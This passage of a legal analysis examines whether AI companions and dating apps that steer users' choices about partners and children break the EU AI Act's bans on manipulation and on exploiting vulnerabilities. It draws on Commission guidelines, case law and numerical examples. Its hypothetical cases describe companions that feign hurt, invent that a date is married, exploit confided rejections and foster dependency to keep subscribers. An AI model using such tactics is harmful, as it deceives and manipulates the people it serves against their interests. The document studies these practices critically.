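The requirement that a technique impair a person's ability to make an informed decision is the hardest to apply to emotional pressure, because guilt, unlike a lie about fertility, doesn't change what the person knows. The European Commission partly solves this in paragraph 78, where it refers to "informed and autonomous decisions", so that a loss of free choice counts too. In paragraph 79, it also includes "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour" among the things a person needs to understand. A user who knows everything about her boyfriend may still lack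 that understanding if she doesn't know that her AI companion sounds hurt because such messages keep people subscribed.

Under paragraph 81, an assessor starts by considering the decision-making of an average individual within the targeted group. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that this perspective may not help when a system writes highly personalised messages, and the European Commission allows an assessor to consider specific individuals in such cases. For example, a reminder of a miscarriage may matter far more to the woman who had it than to an average user.

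The last element requires comparing what the person did with what they would have done otherwise. This may be obvious from the messages when someone cancels a first date, but it seldom is when a marriage ends, because the couple may have been arguing for years. Some people also never make a decision and keep putting off having a child until it is too late. The article refers only to taking a decision, but the European Commission extends this in paragraph 77 to behaving in a way that the person otherwise would not have. Repeated postponement probably qualifies if the system contributed to it.

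### Three companions compared

Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that she is meeting a man from a dating app tomorrow. One companion says it will be hurt if she goes. Another makes up a claim that the man is married. A third says it thinks she would be happier single and gives its reasons.

The invented marriage is the easiest of these to bring under the article. The claim is false, it concerns a fact that most people would treat as decisive, and it explains why she cancelled. The provider could argue that its model hallucinated, and that might be an adequate defence for a single error if the provider had warned users and built in safeguards. It would be much less convincing if the companion regularly invented faults in users' dates but never virtues.

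The companion that openly argues for staying single is the least likely to breach the ban. It may be wrong, and its provider may earn more from single people, but the user can see what it is recommending and disagree with its reasons. Open argument could still become manipulative if the companion used false statistics or deliberately repeated the argument when she was most upset. Repetition matters too, so forty reminders over six months that dating is tiring would need closer scrutiny than one honest conversation.

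The companion that claims it will be hurt is the hardest to classify. Its message could count as deceptive, because the provider has no good grounds for claiming that its software suffers when a user goes out. But the user knows that it is software, and may take the hurt as part of a story she enjoys. It is safer to analyse the message as a manipulative technique, because under paragraph 68 it can count as one even if she recognises the pressure, provided that she cannot resist it.

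A real AI companion could easily combine these approaches. The European Commission warns in paragraph 75 that manipulation can make people less likely to question false information. A user who already feels guilty about going may be more willing to believe that the man is married.

### Case 1, element by element

In case 1, a subscriber tells the companion about a date, and it replies in a wounded tone about an old rejection. The company developed and sells the app, so it is a provider that has placed an AI system on the market.

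The technique is probably manipulative, because the app reminded the subscriber of a painful rejection he had told it about in confidence, at the moment when the reminder would hurt most. This closely resembles the European Commission's example of personalised manipulation. The message is not subliminal, since he can read all of it, and the reminder is not a lie, since the rejection really happened. If the app is also exploiting his loneliness, paragraph 109 is relevant. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), but exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

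One such reply among thousands might be incidental, so an assessor would want to compare how the app responds when many subscribers mention dates with how it responds when they mention football or a dentist's appointment. If the wounded tone appears mainly before dates, it is probably not accidental.

Keeping a man at home with the app on a Friday night changes his behaviour, whatever the commercial reason. The company would probably argue that it only wants to keep its subscribers and does not care whether they have girlfriends, but this does not help it much. If internal tests show that the company kept the hurt-sounding replies because they worked, an assessor can establish the objective. Without such documents, the case depends on the likely effect.

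The evidence for an effect is weaker, because the goodbye experiments did not test users who had known their companion for months. A single Friday probably would not meet the material distortion requirement, since he may send two more messages and still go out.

If he cancels date after date over half a year, the distortion is substantial. An assessor then has to show that his ability to make an informed decision was impaired. He knows who the woman is and what he will miss by staying in, but he may not know that the companion's sadness is designed to keep him using it and has been affecting his choices for months. The argument that this ignorance impaired his ability to decide seems sound under paragraph 79, although a court that followed the Commission's call for a narrow interpretation might not accept it.

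There must also be evidence that he would otherwise have gone on the date. His own messages might provide it, for instance if he wrote on Thursday that he was excited and on Friday that he felt too guilty to leave. The evidence would be stronger if the company had randomly given some subscribers a neutral reply and others a hurt-sounding one, then counted how many in each group said afterwards that they had gone on the date. Probably only the company could run this test.

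The European Commission gives two contrasting examples of companion apps. In paragraph 88, it describes an app whose emotional cues make users dependent and may cause significant harm. In paragraph 134, it describes a human-like companion that falls outside the ban because it makes users more engaged but does not otherwise manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Case 1's technique is closer to the first app's, but whether its consequences are also closer depends on what counts as significant harm to a man who is still single.

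The same analysis applies if the companion pushes the other way. An app might remind a hesitant subscriber how his last girlfriend left, and tell him that this one will leave too unless he proposes by Sunday. The technique would be just as manipulative, and an assessor might find causation easier to prove, because a proposal happens on a specific date and the girlfriend can confirm it.

### The argument that some dating apps are prohibited

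Dating apps steer users mainly through design rather than conversation. Taimur (2025) argues in *Manipulative Matchmaking* that some of these apps may already be prohibited AI under certain conditions. The argument starts from a conflict of interest between users, who want to find someone and leave, and the company, which earns money for as long as they stay.

Taimur then describes how dating apps keep people using them. Swiping works like a slot machine because users can't predict which swipe will bring a match. Badges and time-limited boosts turn the search into a game. Notifications such as "someone just liked you" create urgency. Users rarely learn how the app ranks profiles. On Hinge, a feature that users call "rose jail" puts some of the most suitable profiles behind a paid extra. These features can adapt to each user's behaviour in real time. Taimur's central claim is that their combined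 effect over time impairs people's ability to decide freely, even if each feature looks harmless alone. Because the AI Act aims to prevent harm, a regulator could act on the design's likely effects without proof that it had harmed a particular user.

Taimur makes this argument harder than it needs to be by treating influence outside a person's awareness as a separate requirement that every prohibited system must meet. In the European Commission's view, only subliminal techniques have to work beyond awareness, and people who notice manipulation but cannot resist it are also protected. Many dating app users know that they swipe too much, and that knowledge would count against them under Taimur's test but not under the Commission's.

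A more serious problem is that the ban covers only AI systems that deploy the technique, and a badge or a paywall does not need AI. Profile ranking and notification timing are better candidates for the ban. Another is that the uncertainty of swiping comes partly from other users, who may not swipe back, so no designer could remove it entirely.

The evidence of harm is also weaker than it looks. Taimur reports that approximately 30% of users show clinical symptoms associated with addiction, including heightened sensitivity to rejection and an anxious style of attachment. But people with these traits may be more drawn to dating apps. Even if the apps cause compulsive use, that does not show that users would otherwise have found a partner. Article 5(1)(a) covers decisions about using an app as well as decisions about relationships, so a regulator could act on compulsive use alone, but that would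 do little to establish that the apps steer people away from relationships.

Taimur acknowledges several of these difficulties. Companies can argue that people use the apps a lot because they like them. The effects build up slowly and are hard to attribute to any one feature. Regulators had set no useful precedent when the article appeared. Taimur also appeals to the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers psychological integrity. Article 8 may affect how courts interpret the AI Act, since the European Commission says in paragraph 51 that they must read the Act in the light of fundamental rights, but it cannot provide evidence that a decision was distorted.

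The article ends with a more modest and much more persuasive proposal to prohibit only features that demonstrably manipulate people. A regulator could test whether an app sends "someone just liked you" when nobody has, or whether it times such messages to interrupt conversations that are going well. The regulator would not have to decide whether Tinder as a whole is manipulative.

### How the Match Group case ended

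Taimur's main case study is an American lawsuit against Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge. Six users sued in a federal court in California on Valentine's Day 2024, hoping to represent other users in a class action. Ortutay (2024), in *Dateless?*, reported their claim that the apps' addictive features encourage "compulsive" use. They also said that the company had locked users into a "perpetual pay-to-play loop", according to *Tinder, Hinge Lawsuit Claims Dating Apps Are Intentionally Designed to Be Addictive*, which summarises the 59-page complaint.

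Top Class Actions' *Tinder, Hinge class action claims apps are purposely addictive* reports that Match Group called the claims "preposterous" because countless people had started relationships through the apps and then deleted them. That is a fair point against the claim that the apps do not work, but a weaker one against the claim that they keep users searching for longer than necessary, because an app can help some users find partners while delaying others.

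The court never decided who was right. In December 2024, a magistrate judge found that the dispute belonged in arbitration (Whitford, 2024, *Match Group addictive design lawsuit should be arbitrated, US judge says*). The users had agreed to this private procedure in the apps' terms of service, but they had argued that the agreement was unconscionable. Each user would have to bring a claim individually, according to their lawyers' page, *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (Clarkson Law Firm, 2024). The court put the lawsuit on hold, and it ended a year later, according to *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (MLex, 2025).

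Taimur describes the proceedings as ongoing, but they have since ended. The lawsuit still illustrates how lawyers might present addictive design as a legal wrong, but it is not evidence that the design is addictive, because no court tested the allegations. The users also relied on American consumer protection law rather than on anything like Article 5. Similar American lawsuits may well end the same way. Morrison and Smithurst (2025), in *Swiping Right to Arbitration*, found that almost all major dating apps have broad arbitration clauses, usually with a waiver of class actions. The French app Happn is an exception.

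### Does the ban assume too rational a user?

In the thesis *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine (2025) makes the more fundamental criticism that EU law relies on mistaken beliefs about human rationality and free will, and that its ban on manipulation therefore misses a wide range of manipulative practices. Boine calls for broader interpretations of "subliminal" and "purposeful".

The criticism is particularly strong for decisions about partners and children. Article 5(1)(a) compares what someone decided with what they would otherwise have decided, as if they had a settled preference before the AI system influenced them. Many people have no such preference and find out whether they want a child partly by talking about it. Someone who has discussed it with an AI companion for two years may have no earlier opinion to compare the decision with.

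The European Commission interprets the law as not requiring users to be perfectly rational. A footnote to its discussion of the average consumer cites *Compass Banca*, a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. The Commission also includes the exploitation of biases in its definition of manipulative techniques. But the ban still needs a limit, because almost any advice about marriage or children plays on some bias, if only through its choice of words.

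This answers the charge that the law ignores bias, but it leaves open how to compare a decision with a preference that never existed. The best reply is to compare people with each other. If a companion sends manipulative messages to one randomly chosen group of users and neutral messages to another, and more people in the first group cancel their dates, then the technique changed some decisions, even if nobody knows what any of the users truly wanted. This test would work well for an app that treats thousands of users alike, but badly for a companion that has spent two years learning how to influence one man, because nobody else received the same messages.

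## Deciding whether a changed decision about a partner or child is significant harm

If an assessor has proved everything else in case 1, including that the companion's hurt-sounding messages led the subscriber to cancel his dates for six months, the remaining condition is significant harm to him, another person or a group. He is still single, is healthy and solvent, and says he enjoys his evenings with the app. The AI Act does not define significant harm, and in paragraph 91 of the Guidelines the European Commission leaves assessors to judge it on the facts of each case.

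### Types of harm and how to weigh them

The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types (paragraph 86). Physical harm includes injury to someone's health, but bruises and temporary discomfort usually fall below the threshold. Psychological harm includes damage to mental health and emotional well-being, which may build up slowly and go unnoticed at first. Financial harm has no minimum figure. In its first yearly review of the list of bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission says it will watch how national authorities interpret "significant financial harm" in cases of fraud.

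Decisions about children fit these types of harm unevenly. If a chatbot frightens a woman off the pill and she conceives without wanting to, the physical harm is obvious, because pregnancy has large effects on the body. Unnecessary egg freezing costs thousands of euros and involves hormone injections and a minor operation. But economic harm gives strange results if an assessor relies on it alone. Raising a child is expensive, so a system that talked people into parenthood would nearly always look worse than one that talked them out of it, even though some people grieve for the children they never had.

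In paragraph 92, the European Commission suggests several factors for deciding whether harm is significant. The table applies them to steering in both directions.

| Factor | Steering towards a child | Steering away from a child |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Postnatal depression counts for much more than a few tired months | Lasting grief counts for much more than occasional regret |
| Context and cumulative effects | A mother already in debt may lose her home | Small nudges to wait may use up a woman's last fertile years |
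| Scale and intensity | One frightened user, or thousands | One discouraged user, or thousands |
| Vulnerability | A sixteen-year-old has more to lose than most adults | A user with a disability may have few other people to ask |
| Duration and reversibility | Parenthood is permanent | At 28 she can change her mind, but at 44 she probably can't |

Duration and reversibility seem to help an assessor most, because the Commission says that long-lasting or irreversible harm typically meets the threshold. But a lasting result, such as a happy marriage, is not necessarily harmful.

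The European Commission derives these factors by analogy from other EU law, and the judgments it cites are about nature conservation. One of them, *Sweetman* (2013), concerned a road near Galway that would have permanently destroyed about a hectare and a half of protected limestone pavement. The EU's Court of Justice treated the permanent loss of even part of such a habitat as an adverse effect on the site. A court might reason similarly about lost years of fertility, but the analogy is limited because a person can come to like the result of a changed decision.

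Whether an AI companion has caused significant harm depends largely on whether emotional dependency is itself a harm or only leads to harm. The European Commission is inconsistent on this. In its paragraph 88 example, dependency comes before harms such as suicidal behaviour. But paragraph 116, which is about children, lists dependency as a psychological harm, and paragraph 134 mentions "unhealthy attachment and dependency" alongside serious harms. If dependency counts, the subscriber in case 1 may already have suffered significant harm, provided that he really struggles to get through an evening without the app. If it doesn't, an assessor would need to find another harm, such as depression or insomnia. The subscriber's statement that he is happy is evidence against harm, although people with addictions often say they are fine.

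The harm may also fall on someone other than the user. If an AI companion wears down an engaged woman until she leaves her fiancé, he may become seriously ill. In paragraph 120 of its guidelines, the European Commission wants assessors to include effects on people who never used the system. Ordinary heartbreak presumably isn't significant harm, because then every break-up would qualify.

### When the user likes the result

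A 29-year-old woman who had planned to wait before having children has a daughter because a chatbot frightened her about infertility. At 35 she adores the girl. A man who wanted a family gives up dating because of his AI companion, and finds at 50 that he likes living alone. Both are healthy and solvent, but both lost a free choice about one of the most important matters in their lives. Neither would call the result damage, and the mother might well be offended by the suggestion.

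The AI Act's preamble leaves some room to treat the lost choice itself as the harm. According to Mishcon's *Recital 5*, a law firm's online copy of one passage from the preamble, the harm that AI causes may be "material or immaterial". Recital 29, which explains the bans, refers to harms "in particular" to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. The phrase "in particular" normally introduces examples rather than a complete list.

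The structure of Article 5(1)(a) suggests the opposite. If an impaired ability to decide were itself significant harm, the requirement of significant harm would add nothing to the earlier conditions. In paragraph 134, the European Commission clearly assumes that some AI systems manipulate people without causing significant harm. As the Commission also explains in its review, the rules on high-risk systems refer to risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, whereas Article 5(1)(a) refers only to harm. A court could infer that the drafters would have mentioned rights here too if they had wanted an infringement of rights to be enough.

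One solution is to count a lost choice as significant harm only when the decision is major and its result is hard to undo. The harm condition would then cover manipulating someone into having a child but still exclude many cases, such as manipulating someone's choice of phone. This rule seems sensible, but the article doesn't contain it, and a court that interprets the bans narrowly is unlikely to add it.

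A provider could also argue that a good result outweighs the harm. The European Commission reasons this way about a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, finding no significant harm because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. But almost everyone agrees that people are healthier if they don't smoke, and there is no such agreement about whether a particular woman should become a mother. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that having a child may change what a person values. If so, the woman is no more neutral a judge at 35 than she was at 29. She loves her daughter, but she might have been just as attached to the life she had planned.

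An assessor can often avoid this problem, because Article 5(1)(a) also covers harm that is reasonably likely. In paragraph 94, the European Commission connects this to what the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen. If a chatbot frightens ten thousand women into early pregnancy, some will develop postnatal depression, some will have dangerous complications, and others will raise a child alone with very little money. The provider can foresee these harms without knowing which women will suffer them, and it is no defence that many others are delighted with their babies. However, the ban would still apply because some of the women suffer these harms, not because all of them lost the choice.

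### How courts have valued a lost choice

Courts have dealt with wanted and unwanted children in claims against doctors. In *McFarlane v Tayside Health Board* (1999), a Scottish couple with four children stopped using contraception after the health board told them that the husband's vasectomy had worked. They then had a healthy fifth child. The wife claimed £10,000 for the pregnancy and birth, and the couple claimed £100,000 for the cost of raising their daughter.

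The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed the wife's claim but rejected the claim for the cost of raising the child. Lord Steyn believed that ordinary commuters on the London Underground would refuse to make the health board pay for a healthy child's upbringing. Lord Millett accepted that parents could decide that another child would be a burden, but said that society had to regard a healthy baby as a benefit on balance. He would have awarded the couple a modest sum for losing the freedom to limit their family's size.

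The House of Lords adopted his idea four years later in *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003). Karina Rees was severely visually impaired and had asked for sterilisation because she feared she could not look after a child. The surgeon performed the operation negligently, and she had a healthy son. By four votes to three, the Lords refused to award her any of the costs of bringing him up, even the extra costs of her disability. But the majority awarded a fixed £15,000, in addition to damages for the pregnancy and birth, because she had lost the chance "to live her life in the way that she wished and planned".

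The majority said that this sum recognised a wrong and was not meant to compensate her. It would be the same for every parent in her position, whether the child had brought them misery or joy. So a court can recognise a lost choice without deciding that a child is damage. Lord Steyn, who dissented, thought that Parliament, not judges, should create an award like this.

German courts reach a very different result. Since 1980, the Federal Court of Justice has allowed parents to recover the cost of maintaining a child born because a doctor botched a sterilisation. In 1993, one of the Federal Constitutional Court's two senates objected that human dignity forbids treating a child's existence as damage. The other senate accepted the practice in 1997 because it saw the damage as the parents' duty to pay maintenance, not the child. Parents who love their child can therefore still win. But this reasoning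 requires an expense, so it doesn't help someone whose loss is a child they never had.

In France, the Court of Cassation decided in 1991 that a healthy child's existence was not in itself a loss for which the mother could claim, even though her abortion had failed. A court that relied on national practice to interpret the AI Act would therefore find no common European position.

Courts more readily recognise the loss of the ability to have children when a physical injury caused it. In *Whittington Hospital NHS Trust v XX* (2020), a hospital had missed signs of a woman's cervical cancer for years, and the treatment she eventually needed left her infertile. The UK Supreme Court allowed her to recover the cost of commercial surrogacy in California. But a woman whose fertility declines while a chatbot keeps telling her to wait has no comparable injury, because her body would have aged the same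 way without the chatbot.

Judges have also refused to extend the *Rees* award to lost choices in general. In *Shaw v Kovac* (2017), a man died after a heart operation whose risks his doctors had not properly explained. The English Court of Appeal refused to award a separate sum for his loss of autonomy. In the same year, Singapore's highest court decided *ACB v Thomson Medical*, in which a fertility clinic had used a stranger's sperm instead of the husband's. The judges thought autonomy was too vague to count as damage by itself, but they compensated the mother for the lost genetic connection, awarding her 30% of the cost of raising the child.

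### Dov Fox's account of reproductive wrongs

The American legal scholar Dov Fox argues in *Birth Rights and Wrongs* (2019) that the law should recognise interference with reproductive plans as an injury in its own right. He describes three ways professionals cause this injury. They may deprive people of parenthood, for instance by letting frozen embryos thaw. They may impose parenthood, as in a failed sterilisation. Or they may confound it, as when a clinic uses the wrong donor's sperm and the parents have a different child from the one they planned.

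Fox's account fits steering better than the court cases do, because he treats unwanted parenthood and unwanted childlessness as comparable losses and doesn't require a physical injury for either. The two versions of the campaign chatbot in case 4 would impose parenthood on some users and deprive others of it. Fox would base damages on how seriously the loss affects the person's life, then reduce them according to the chance that the same loss would have happened without the wrong. For example, a woman who would probably never have conceived from her lost embryos would receive less than one with good prospects.

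But Fox's account assumes that a person had a plan and somebody else thwarted it, as when Karina Rees knew that she wanted no children. An AI system's manipulation may change the plan itself, so that a woman leaves her appointment with exactly what she asked for. The account fits fairly well if she had a clear plan before the manipulation and wrote it down or told her friends. It fits badly if she was still making up her mind, although she may then be easier to manipulate.

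### The right to become a parent, or not to

The European Court of Human Rights considered both the decision to become a parent and the decision not to in *Evans v United Kingdom* (2007). Natallie Evans and her partner had created six embryos before surgeons removed her ovaries, and these were her only chance of having a genetic child. The couple then separated and he withdrew his consent to the use of the embryos, so British law required the clinic to destroy them.

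The court accepted that the European Convention's right to private life protects the decision whether to become a parent. It still ruled against the applicant, by thirteen votes to four, because the right also protected her former partner's decision, there was no European consensus on the question, and the UK had considerable freedom to draw a clear line.

*Evans* is about having children. For decisions about finding a partner, an assessor could use *Niemietz v Germany* (1992), in which the same court held that private life includes, to some degree, a right to form and develop relationships with other people. That principle would cover the subscriber in case 1, although neither judgment concerned a private company that talked someone out of a decision.

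These rights matter for the AI Act through the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose Article 7 protects private and family life. Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning. The European Commission names Article 7 among the rights that the bans are meant to uphold (paragraph 8). An assessor can therefore argue that a decision about parenthood deserves more weight than a decision about a phone, whether the system pushed towards children or away from them. But *Evans* does not show that losing such a decision is always significant harm. The court found no violation, although the applicant had permanently lost her last chance.

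The damages cases prove even less about the AI Act. "Significant harm" is a term of EU law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. British judges were deciding how much negligent doctors should pay, a separate question from whether a company may put a product on the market. Their judgments still help to answer the common objection that a healthy parent with a healthy child cannot have lost anything. In *Rees*, a senior court disagreed and valued the loss at £15,000.

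### Ten thousand partnerships

Serious effects on a few people may be easy to miss when millions use the same app. Suppose a dating app has 2,000,000 single users, each with a 10% chance of finding a partner within a year, and its manipulative design lowers that chance to 9.5%. About 10,000 fewer users would find a partner that year, 190,000 instead of 200,000.

At the end of the year, 1,810,000 users are still single, and 1,800,000 of them would have been single anyway. So only 10,000 of them, about 0.55% or one in 181, are single because of the app, and nobody can tell which ones. The true share could be higher, since 10,000 is a net figure and the design might help some users while hindering more. If one of the single users complained, the provider could correctly reply that she would almost certainly have been single regardless.

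Many of the 10,000 will meet someone later. If the chances stay the same every year, the average wait for a partner rises from 10 years to about 10.5. But after five years, about 33,000 more users are still single than would have been without the manipulation, or about 2.7% of all users still single by then. A half-year delay may matter much more to a woman of 39 who wants a child than to a man of 25.

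Whether this is significant harm depends partly on how an assessor describes it. The European Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but says in paragraph 91 that individual effects must always be material and significant. A half-point drop in each user's chances is trivial, even across two million users. But the same effect can also be described as 10,000 people each losing a relationship, and each of those losses may be serious.

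The second description is more convincing because regulators think about dangerous products this way. A medicine that gives one patient in 200 a stroke harms those patients, even if no doctor can say which strokes it caused. The AI Act has a similar preventive purpose, and it covers harm to a "group of persons". But this only solves the problem that the victims are unknown. An assessor still has to show that losing a partnership is significant harm to the person who loses it, or that it leads to significant harm often enough. If 500 of the 10,000 became seriously depressed as a result, it would be hard to argue that the app was harmless. If all 10,000 were only a bit disappointed, the size of the group would not make the harm significant.

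If each lost partnership were worth £15,000, the amount awarded in *Rees*, the total loss would be £150 million. Divided among everyone who stayed single, in the way that Fox reduces damages for uncertainty, it would be about £83 each. This is a rough calculation, since no court has valued a lost partnership this way and the *Rees* award was for something else, but it shows that the same harm would be much easier to dismiss when measured per person than as a total.

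The result also depends on whether the app makes partnerships more or less likely. If the same manipulative design raised the chance to 10.5%, there would be 10,000 more partnerships, and few people would call that a harm. But some of those couples would be miserable, and some users might be trapped with a violent partner they would otherwise have avoided. An assessor should look for those effects as carefully as for loneliness.

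Fewer partnerships may also mean fewer births, but a lower birth rate is probably not significant harm by itself. In paragraph 86, the European Commission says broader societal harms may compound harm to people. Governments also disagree about whether they want more births, and it would be odd for an app's legality to change with population forecasts.

### Should the threshold be lower?

SciencesPo DIGILAW Clinique, a university law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, want the AI Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as psychological damage even without physical harm. In their report on AI companions, they argue that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. The Guidelines explicitly include psychological harm, so this overstates what they exclude. But the criticism is fair if it means that users who are dependent but not ill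 may get no protection, since the Commission's examples leave this unclear.

The report suggests defining the harm with mental health standards, perhaps those of the World Health Organization. This definition would cover the subscriber in case 1 if he had become anxious and unable to do without the app, but not the mother who adores her daughter or the man who likes living alone, because neither has a mental health problem. Elsewhere, SciencesPo DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC use a much broader definition for their own analysis, one that includes any distortion of a user's behaviour. That would cover the mother and the man, but also a companion that persuaded someone to stay up for ten more minutes.

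Their evidence for a lower threshold is also limited. They tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI with invented users, and concluded that people can easily become anxious and dependent. Tests like these can show how an app encourages dependency, but not how many real users become dependent. The report presents its recommendations as a draft for further work, which seems appropriate.

EU lawmakers have already found ways to regulate AI without asking whether it causes significant harm. The ban on non-consensual intimate imagery depends on consent, which William Fry says must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A consent test would be difficult to apply to steering, because a user can agree to talk to a companion every day without agreeing to each way it may influence her. The proposed KIDS Act offers a closer model. *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS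 Act* (Zarkos, 2026) contrasts Article 5's conditions on distorted behaviour and harm with the proposal's test of whether minors are likely to become emotionally dependent. Under that test, a regulator would not have to prove further injury, but it would still have to draw Roeingh's line between regular use and reliance.

There is a good case for keeping a high threshold in Article 5. The fines are so large that companies need to know in advance what the law forbids. If losing a choice were enough to count as significant harm, companies might stop their assistants from saying anything useful about marriage or fertility. A woman who asked about her chances of conceiving at 41 might then get a list of helplines instead of a frank answer. Regulators would also have to judge whether people were better off married or single, and many people would reasonably object to officials doing that, even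 with good intentions.

The European Commission has not proposed lowering the threshold. Most of the EU countries that took part in its review saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because there was little experience of applying them. Only a little over 10% of the 547 organisations and individuals that answered a public consultation proposed further bans, although the Commission counted those who skipped the question as satisfied. The Commission plans to keep monitoring AI companions. The review is weak evidence that the present test works, because it was about which practices to ban, not the meaning of significant harm. When the review was published in May 2026, the enforcement rules had not begun to apply.

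For now, the Commission could fix the clearest problem without new legislation by revising its Guidelines to say that severe dependency is itself a psychological harm, for adults as well as children. It could add that the importance and permanence of a decision affect how serious the resulting harm is. That would make case 4 easier to prove, because a needless pregnancy and the loss of a last chance to conceive would both weigh heavily. The change on dependency would also help in case 1 if the subscriber had become severely dependent. If he is well, can stop using the app whenever he likes and enjoys his Fridays at home, Article 5(1)(a) probably does not protect the choice he lost.

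## Testing for exploitation of a vulnerability

The subscriber in case 1 might have a better claim if he were 16. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans systems that exploit "any of the vulnerabilities" of a person or group "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Like Article 5(1)(a), it also requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm.

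Unlike Article 5(1)(a), this ban does not require an assessor to show that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains in paragraph 113 of the Guidelines that vulnerable people already have less of this ability and cannot protect themselves as other adults might. Suppose an AI companion openly urges a 17-year-old girl to marry her boyfriend on her eighteenth birthday, and gives its reasons. This would probably be lawful persuasion if she were 30, but because she is 17, the companion may be exploiting her immaturity despite its openness.

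This test is easier, but it limits what can cause the user's weakness. In paragraph 102, the European Commission interprets "vulnerabilities" broadly, to include cognitive, emotional and physical weaknesses, but only if they result from the person's age, disability or socio-economic situation. A 70-year-old who is miserable after a quarrel with his son is vulnerable, but not because of his age.

Under paragraph 125, assessors should look at the dominant aspect of the practice when both bans seem to apply. They should use Article 5(1)(b) if the system targets one of the listed groups or its weaknesses, and Article 5(1)(a) if the same approach would work on anybody.

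### Teenagers and older users

Teenagers under 18 are the clearest case. The European Commission considers children particularly likely to form attachments to AI systems (paragraph 105). One of its examples is a human-like system that simulates emotions, encourages unhealthy attachment and distorts children's understanding of "authentic human relationships" (paragraph 116). A companion that teaches a 15-year-old boy to expect a girlfriend who never disagrees with him would fit this description well. The Commission adds that a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children, and recommends precaution where the harm is uncertain (paragraph 115).

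An AI companion for teenagers is unlawful under this ban only if it exploits their age and is likely to cause significant harm. AI Laws' *Deathly Chatbots under the AI Act* applies the ban to Character.AI, whose vulnerable users are mainly minors, and finds that the AI Act's risk-based approach has difficulty with psychological harm. The proposed KIDS Act would add separate duties towards minors.

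The European Commission describes older people as vulnerable because of reduced cognitive capacity, even without dementia, and difficulty with complex technology (paragraph 106). An AI companion that falsely tells a forgetful 79-year-old widower that he has already cancelled lunch with a woman he likes would be exploiting his age. It is less clear what protects a 79-year-old widower with an excellent memory. His grief may make him easy to influence, but a younger widower could be just as affected, so this vulnerability may not be due to age.

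### A woman of 38 who wants a child

A 38-year-old woman wants a child and has no partner. Every week her AI companion reminds her, accurately, that her fertility is declining, until she moves in with a man she has serious doubts about.

Read literally, Article 5(1)(b) seems to protect her. It refers to age without limiting it to childhood or old age, and her fear of running out of time is due to her age. The broad reading of "vulnerabilities" in paragraph 102 includes emotional weaknesses such as fear.

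But the same paragraph says the listed groups need protection because they generally have less capacity to recognise or resist exploitation. The European Commission discusses only children and older people under the heading of age, and a woman of 38 is no worse at recognising pressure than she was at 28. Article 5(1)(b) does not require age to be the only cause of a vulnerability, which weakens a second argument a provider could make, that her vulnerability comes from her sex as much as her age because most men of 38 feel much less of this pressure. Sex is not on the list, and *Gender in a stereo-(gender)typical EU AI law* finds that the AI Act explicitly mentions gender equality only twice in its preamble and once in an article about voluntary codes of conduct.

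The literal reading also applies more easily to a companion that hurries her than to one that delays her. If the companion told her she had plenty of time, her age would make the advice more dangerous, because she has few fertile years left, but it would not obviously make her more likely to believe the advice. Article 5(1)(b) requires age to be the source of the vulnerability, and here it would only increase the harm.

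A court that followed the Guidelines would probably find that her age does not make her vulnerable. Article 5(1)(a) could still apply if the companion used a manipulative technique, such as timing its reminders for the nights when she was most upset. If it only gave her accurate reminders at regular intervals, it may fall outside both bans.

### Mental illness and infertility

The AI Act takes its definition of disability from a 2019 EU directive on accessible products and services. The directive covers people with "long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments" that, together with various barriers, may hinder their full and effective participation in society on an equal basis with others.

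A diagnosis of mental illness is therefore strong evidence of disability but not enough by itself. A man who has had severe anxiety for ten years and rarely leaves home would very probably count as disabled, so an AI companion that used his fear of panic attacks to stop him from dating would be exploiting a disability. Someone who has been depressed for six weeks after a break-up probably would not count as disabled.

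The cases in between depend on what "long-term" means. In *Daouidi* (2016), a case about a kitchen assistant who dislocated his elbow at work, the EU's Court of Justice held that a limitation may be long-term if there is no clear prospect of short-term recovery. The judgment concerned employment law, but it suggests that a woman three months into postnatal depression could qualify if nobody can tell when she will recover.

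Infertility is harder to classify as a disability. It is a physical impairment and often lasts for years, but it may not hinder a person's participation in society. *Z v A Government Department* (2014) concerned an Irish teacher who had no uterus and had become a mother through surrogacy. The Court of Justice accepted that her condition could cause great suffering, but decided that it was not a disability under employment law, because being unable to have a child by conventional means does not in itself prevent someone from working.

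That judgment doesn't settle the question for the AI Act, which defines disability by participation in society rather than at work. An infertile woman could argue that raising children is a large part of social life, and that the cost of treatment, or a law that denies it to single women, is a barrier. A provider would answer that people without children take a full part in society. *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Oxford University Press, 2024) gives the provider some support. It argues that the reference to the directive rules out a broad reading of disability, and it names patients without disabilities among the people whom Article 5(1)(b) leaves out.

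Infertility alone is therefore unlikely to count under Article 5(1)(b), although this is unsettled. It may count if it comes from a disabling illness such as severe endometriosis, or has led to long-term depression. A clinic's chatbot could then send two infertile women the same message pressing them to pay for a sixth round of treatment, and the Article would protect only the one with such an illness or depression.

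### Poverty, migration, bereavement and divorce

The AI Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of a specific social or economic situation. In paragraph 109, the European Commission accepts that temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness may also count. A chatbot could therefore be exploiting the situation of a woman with large debts if it tells her that the benefits for another baby would pay them off. So could a lender's chatbot that offers her easier repayments if she puts off having a child.

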